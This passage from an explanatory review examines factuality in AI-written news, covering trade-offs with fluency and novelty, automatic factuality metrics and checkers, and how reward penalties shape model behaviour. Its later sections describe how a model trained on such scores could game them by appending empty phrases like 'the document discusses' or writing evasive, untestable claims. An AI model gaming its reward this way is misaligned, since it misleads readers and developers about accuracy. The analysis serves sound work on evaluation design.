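Improving factuality seems to do little harm to fluency. When Luo and colleagues compared answers to general chatbot questions, the trained models did better than the originals in most cases on fluency and coherence as well as accuracy. Tagging the key findings also made the medical summaries from 2020 more factual with almost no loss of fluency.

Xie and Ni (2026) studied news directly in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*. They built a program that splits a news summary into claims and looks for evidence in the original article, on Wikipedia and on the web. Two AI models judge whether the evidence contradicts each claim. If it does, a third model rewrites the summary, changing as few words as possible. Three people with training in journalism or related fields rated 50 summaries from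 1 to 5, before and after this process, without knowing which version they were rating.

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual reliability | 3.72 | 4.08 |
| Credibility | 3.69 | 4.05 |
| Readability | 4.31 | 4.27 |

The program seems to have changed very little, even though readers appeared to gain a good deal of reliability with almost no loss of readability. In an automatic test on 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberate error, it left most of the summaries unchanged, and the average factuality score rose only from 81 to 82. With a different model doing the rewriting, it made no changes.

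An average gain of 0.36 over 50 summaries is 18 points in total. If the program had changed five of them, they would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, when the largest possible gain is 4. Xie and Ni don't explain the discrepancy, so the gain in reliability is doubtful. The steady readability rating isn't very informative either, because a text that has barely changed is unlikely to become less readable.

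### Whether the text gets less original

Factuality seems more likely to conflict with novelty. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Nayeon Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that more randomness made text more varied but less factual. Always choosing the most likely word gave the most factual text, but also more repetition. The conflict may depend partly on the method used to choose words. In 2025, Wen Luo and others proposed adjusting the randomness as the model writes, to make text both factual and varied.

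Few researchers seem to have tested directly whether training for factuality makes news writing less original. It probably reduces the amount of new information by making answers shorter. Some of the lost information will have been false, though, and readers are better off without it.

Losing unusual wording may not matter much. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a common measure of originality, which rates a phrase by how rare its word sequences are in a huge collection of text. They paid 26 professional writers to closely read passages of fiction, some by people and some by AI, and judge whether particular expressions made sense, fitted the context and were original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

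Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but even the rarest quarter were judged not creative about 91% of the time. One phrase, by GPT-5, described morning blessings in a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the creative expressions used more ordinary wording than average. In text by two openly available models, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, but this was not true of the human writing.

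The researchers chose fiction partly because it doesn't have to be factual, so the percentages may not apply to news. But an odd phrase has even less value in a report on a council vote than in fiction. An evaluator who gives points for rare wording would mostly be rewarding odd phrases.

Automatic scores for new information can be worse, because they can reward falsehood. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) scored information as newer the lower the probability a language model assigned it. They point out that, as answers to "What is the capital of the United States?", "Washington" gets a low score and "Chicago" a high one.

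### A study in which small errors mattered little

The main result of Chen and colleagues challenges the argument for factuality. They had language models write background text for a question, then had a model use that text to answer it. For comparison, they used passages a search program retrieved from Wikipedia. The table covers 500 questions people had typed into Google.

| Source of the background text | Confirmed by evidence | Contradicted by evidence | Relevance score | Final answers scored as correct |
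|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 32.5% |

The Wikipedia passages were the most factual, but they led to fewer correct answers than the text from LLaMA or ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. For example, when the question was what to call rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids, the search program returned an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the model answered "icy rain".

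An error in a side detail often did not affect the final answer. LLaMA correctly named Billy Hill as the writer of the song "The Glory of Love" and got some details about later recordings wrong, but its final answer was still right. FLAN-T5 named Irving Berlin as the writer, and its final answer was wrong.

The result is limited because most of ChatGPT's shortfall in factuality came from statements that the checking program could neither confirm nor contradict. The program contradicted only 2.8% of ChatGPT's text, compared with 13.8% of the text from FLAN-T5, which produced the worst answers. Relevance can't fully explain the result, since LLaMA's text scored slightly lower for relevance than the Wikipedia passages.

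The correlations show a similar pattern. Almost all the Wikipedia passages were true, so differences in factuality could hardly affect the answers based on them. Factuality varied more among the AI-written texts, and there it was the quality most closely linked to correct answers, with correlations of 0.15 on the questions and 0.24 on a dialogue task. The correlations for relevance were −0.02 and 0.09. All of these are weak, but they don't suggest that factuality is unimportant. Coherence, or how well the sentences of a text fitted together, had no positive correlation with correct answers on either task.

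The finding about side details probably applies only partly to people. A model that needs one name can ignore everything else, whereas a person may remember the wrong singer and repeat the error later. News readers also rarely have a single question in mind, so writers can't easily predict which details are safe to get wrong. The finding applies better when an AI system is the only reader, for example when one program gathers material for another.

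The point about relevance applies more easily to people. An accurate paragraph about ice pellets is useless to a person who asked about acid rain, just as it was to the model. In the break-even formula, the benefit of a true claim is close to zero if it doesn't answer the question. This supports a check on relevance, which neither fluency nor novelty can replace. The passages that scored higher for novelty tended to be slightly less helpful.

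### Scores that a meaningless phrase can raise

Weighting factuality more heavily helps only if the evaluator can measure factuality, and most developers rely on automatic metrics. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six programs that score a summary against its source. These programs therefore measure faithfulness to the source, although they are called factuality metrics.

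The researchers added a phrase with no content, such as "the document discusses", to the end of each summary. On most of the metrics designed for this purpose, scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as they rose when a person corrected a real error. Several metrics gave the phrase alone a higher score than the summary it replaced. On one metric, scores did not rise at all after real corrections. A model trained on such scores could learn to add empty phrases and keep its errors.

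GPT-4o mini, a general language model simply prompted to judge each summary, was much harder to fool. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When documents contradicted well-known facts, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a faithful one 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents.

A judge's preference for the truth over a false source is useful for factuality only while the judge's knowledge is up to date. A judge whose knowledge ends before April 2025 might mark down a correct article about the new Pope.

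### AI checkers on AI-written news

News is hard for automatic checkers because much of it is recent and local. For *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two language models write 92 news stories from prompts with deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 1,337 claims by hand, asked the models whether each was true, and looked up the right answers themselves.

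When GPT-4o checked claims from its own stories, it failed on 39% of those from national or international stories and 80% of those from local ones. In most failures it gave no verdict, and in a few it gave a wrong verdict or a right one for the wrong reason. It also did better on lasting facts, such as a player's nationality, than on events. Yao and colleagues suggest that all these results arise because the model can check what appeared often in its training text.

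They then gave GPT-4o the results of a web search for each claim. The table leaves out the few right verdicts with faulty reasoning.

| Claims | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without search | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| True, with search | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| False, without search | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| False, with search | 70% | 13% | 16% |

Search made the checker much better at catching false claims, but it also made it reject more true ones. Across all 697 claims, search raised the number of right verdicts from 344 to 482 and wrong verdicts from 33 to 92. If a right verdict adds one point and a wrong one subtracts three, search lowered the checker's score from 245 to 206.

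GPT-4o dates from 2024, and tests on BBC stories in February 2026 showed that current models are better at using search. But those stories were easy to find online. Even a good checker may still find no evidence about a local council vote that only one small paper covered.

### How a heavy weight can reward evasive text

Suppose a developer trains a model with GPT-4o as the checker, using search. The developer thinks a false claim is three times as harmful as a true one is useful, so the model gains 1 point for a claim the checker accepts, loses 3 for one it rejects and gets nothing if there is no verdict. On the rates above, the model's average reward is

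- for a true claim, 0.67 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.22
- for a false claim, 0.13 − 3 × 0.70 = −1.97

The model should then make a claim only if its confidence is at least 90%, although the developer intended a threshold of 75%, so it will leave out many claims that would have helped readers. At a penalty of 9, the average reward for a true claim is 0.67 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.68. The model would lose points on average even for true claims, and its best strategy would be to make no claims the checker could test. This happens at any penalty above about 4.5.

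A model in this position would learn to write sentences like "Elmsworth council voted on Tuesday on a matter concerning a bridge", or to avoid local news altogether. The checker's mistakes on true claims cause this problem, and weighting factuality more heavily makes it worse.

One remedy is to reward the model for detail. For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested a reward that adds together factual precision, a bonus that grows with the number of supported claims, and a relevance score. It prevented evasiveness but did little for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, while its precision stayed at about 63%. For Qwen3-8B, neither figure changed much.

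They also tested an all-or-nothing reward, which a model gets only if a checker finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer. Adding obvious truths to an answer can offset an error when the score is an average, but not under this reward. The reward does seem to favour short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 2 claims has a 90% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. In practice the models didn't become evasive, possibly because the training method also penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Qwen3-8B's precision rose by about 2 points and its helpfulness fell by about 3, while Llama 3.1 8B became more helpful and no more precise.

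Ramprasad and Wallace recommend giving more weight to a text's main points, so that filler does not raise the score, and testing metrics on errors of different severity. They tried a simple version of the second idea, using summaries at two levels of factuality, but did not test the first. Using several checkers, as Xie and Ni did, should reduce the number of true claims rejected because one checker is wrong, but their program was so conservative that it left most of the errors in place.

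A simpler correction is to adjust the penalty to account for the checker's mistakes. The developer can test the checker on claims already known to be true or false, count its mistakes, and calculate which penalty makes the model speak at the intended level of confidence. For GPT-4o with search, a penalty of about 1.9 would bring the break-even point back to 75%. Without search, the checker misses so many false claims that the penalty would have to be about 6. The right penalty can therefore be well below or well above the error cost ratio the developer has in mind.
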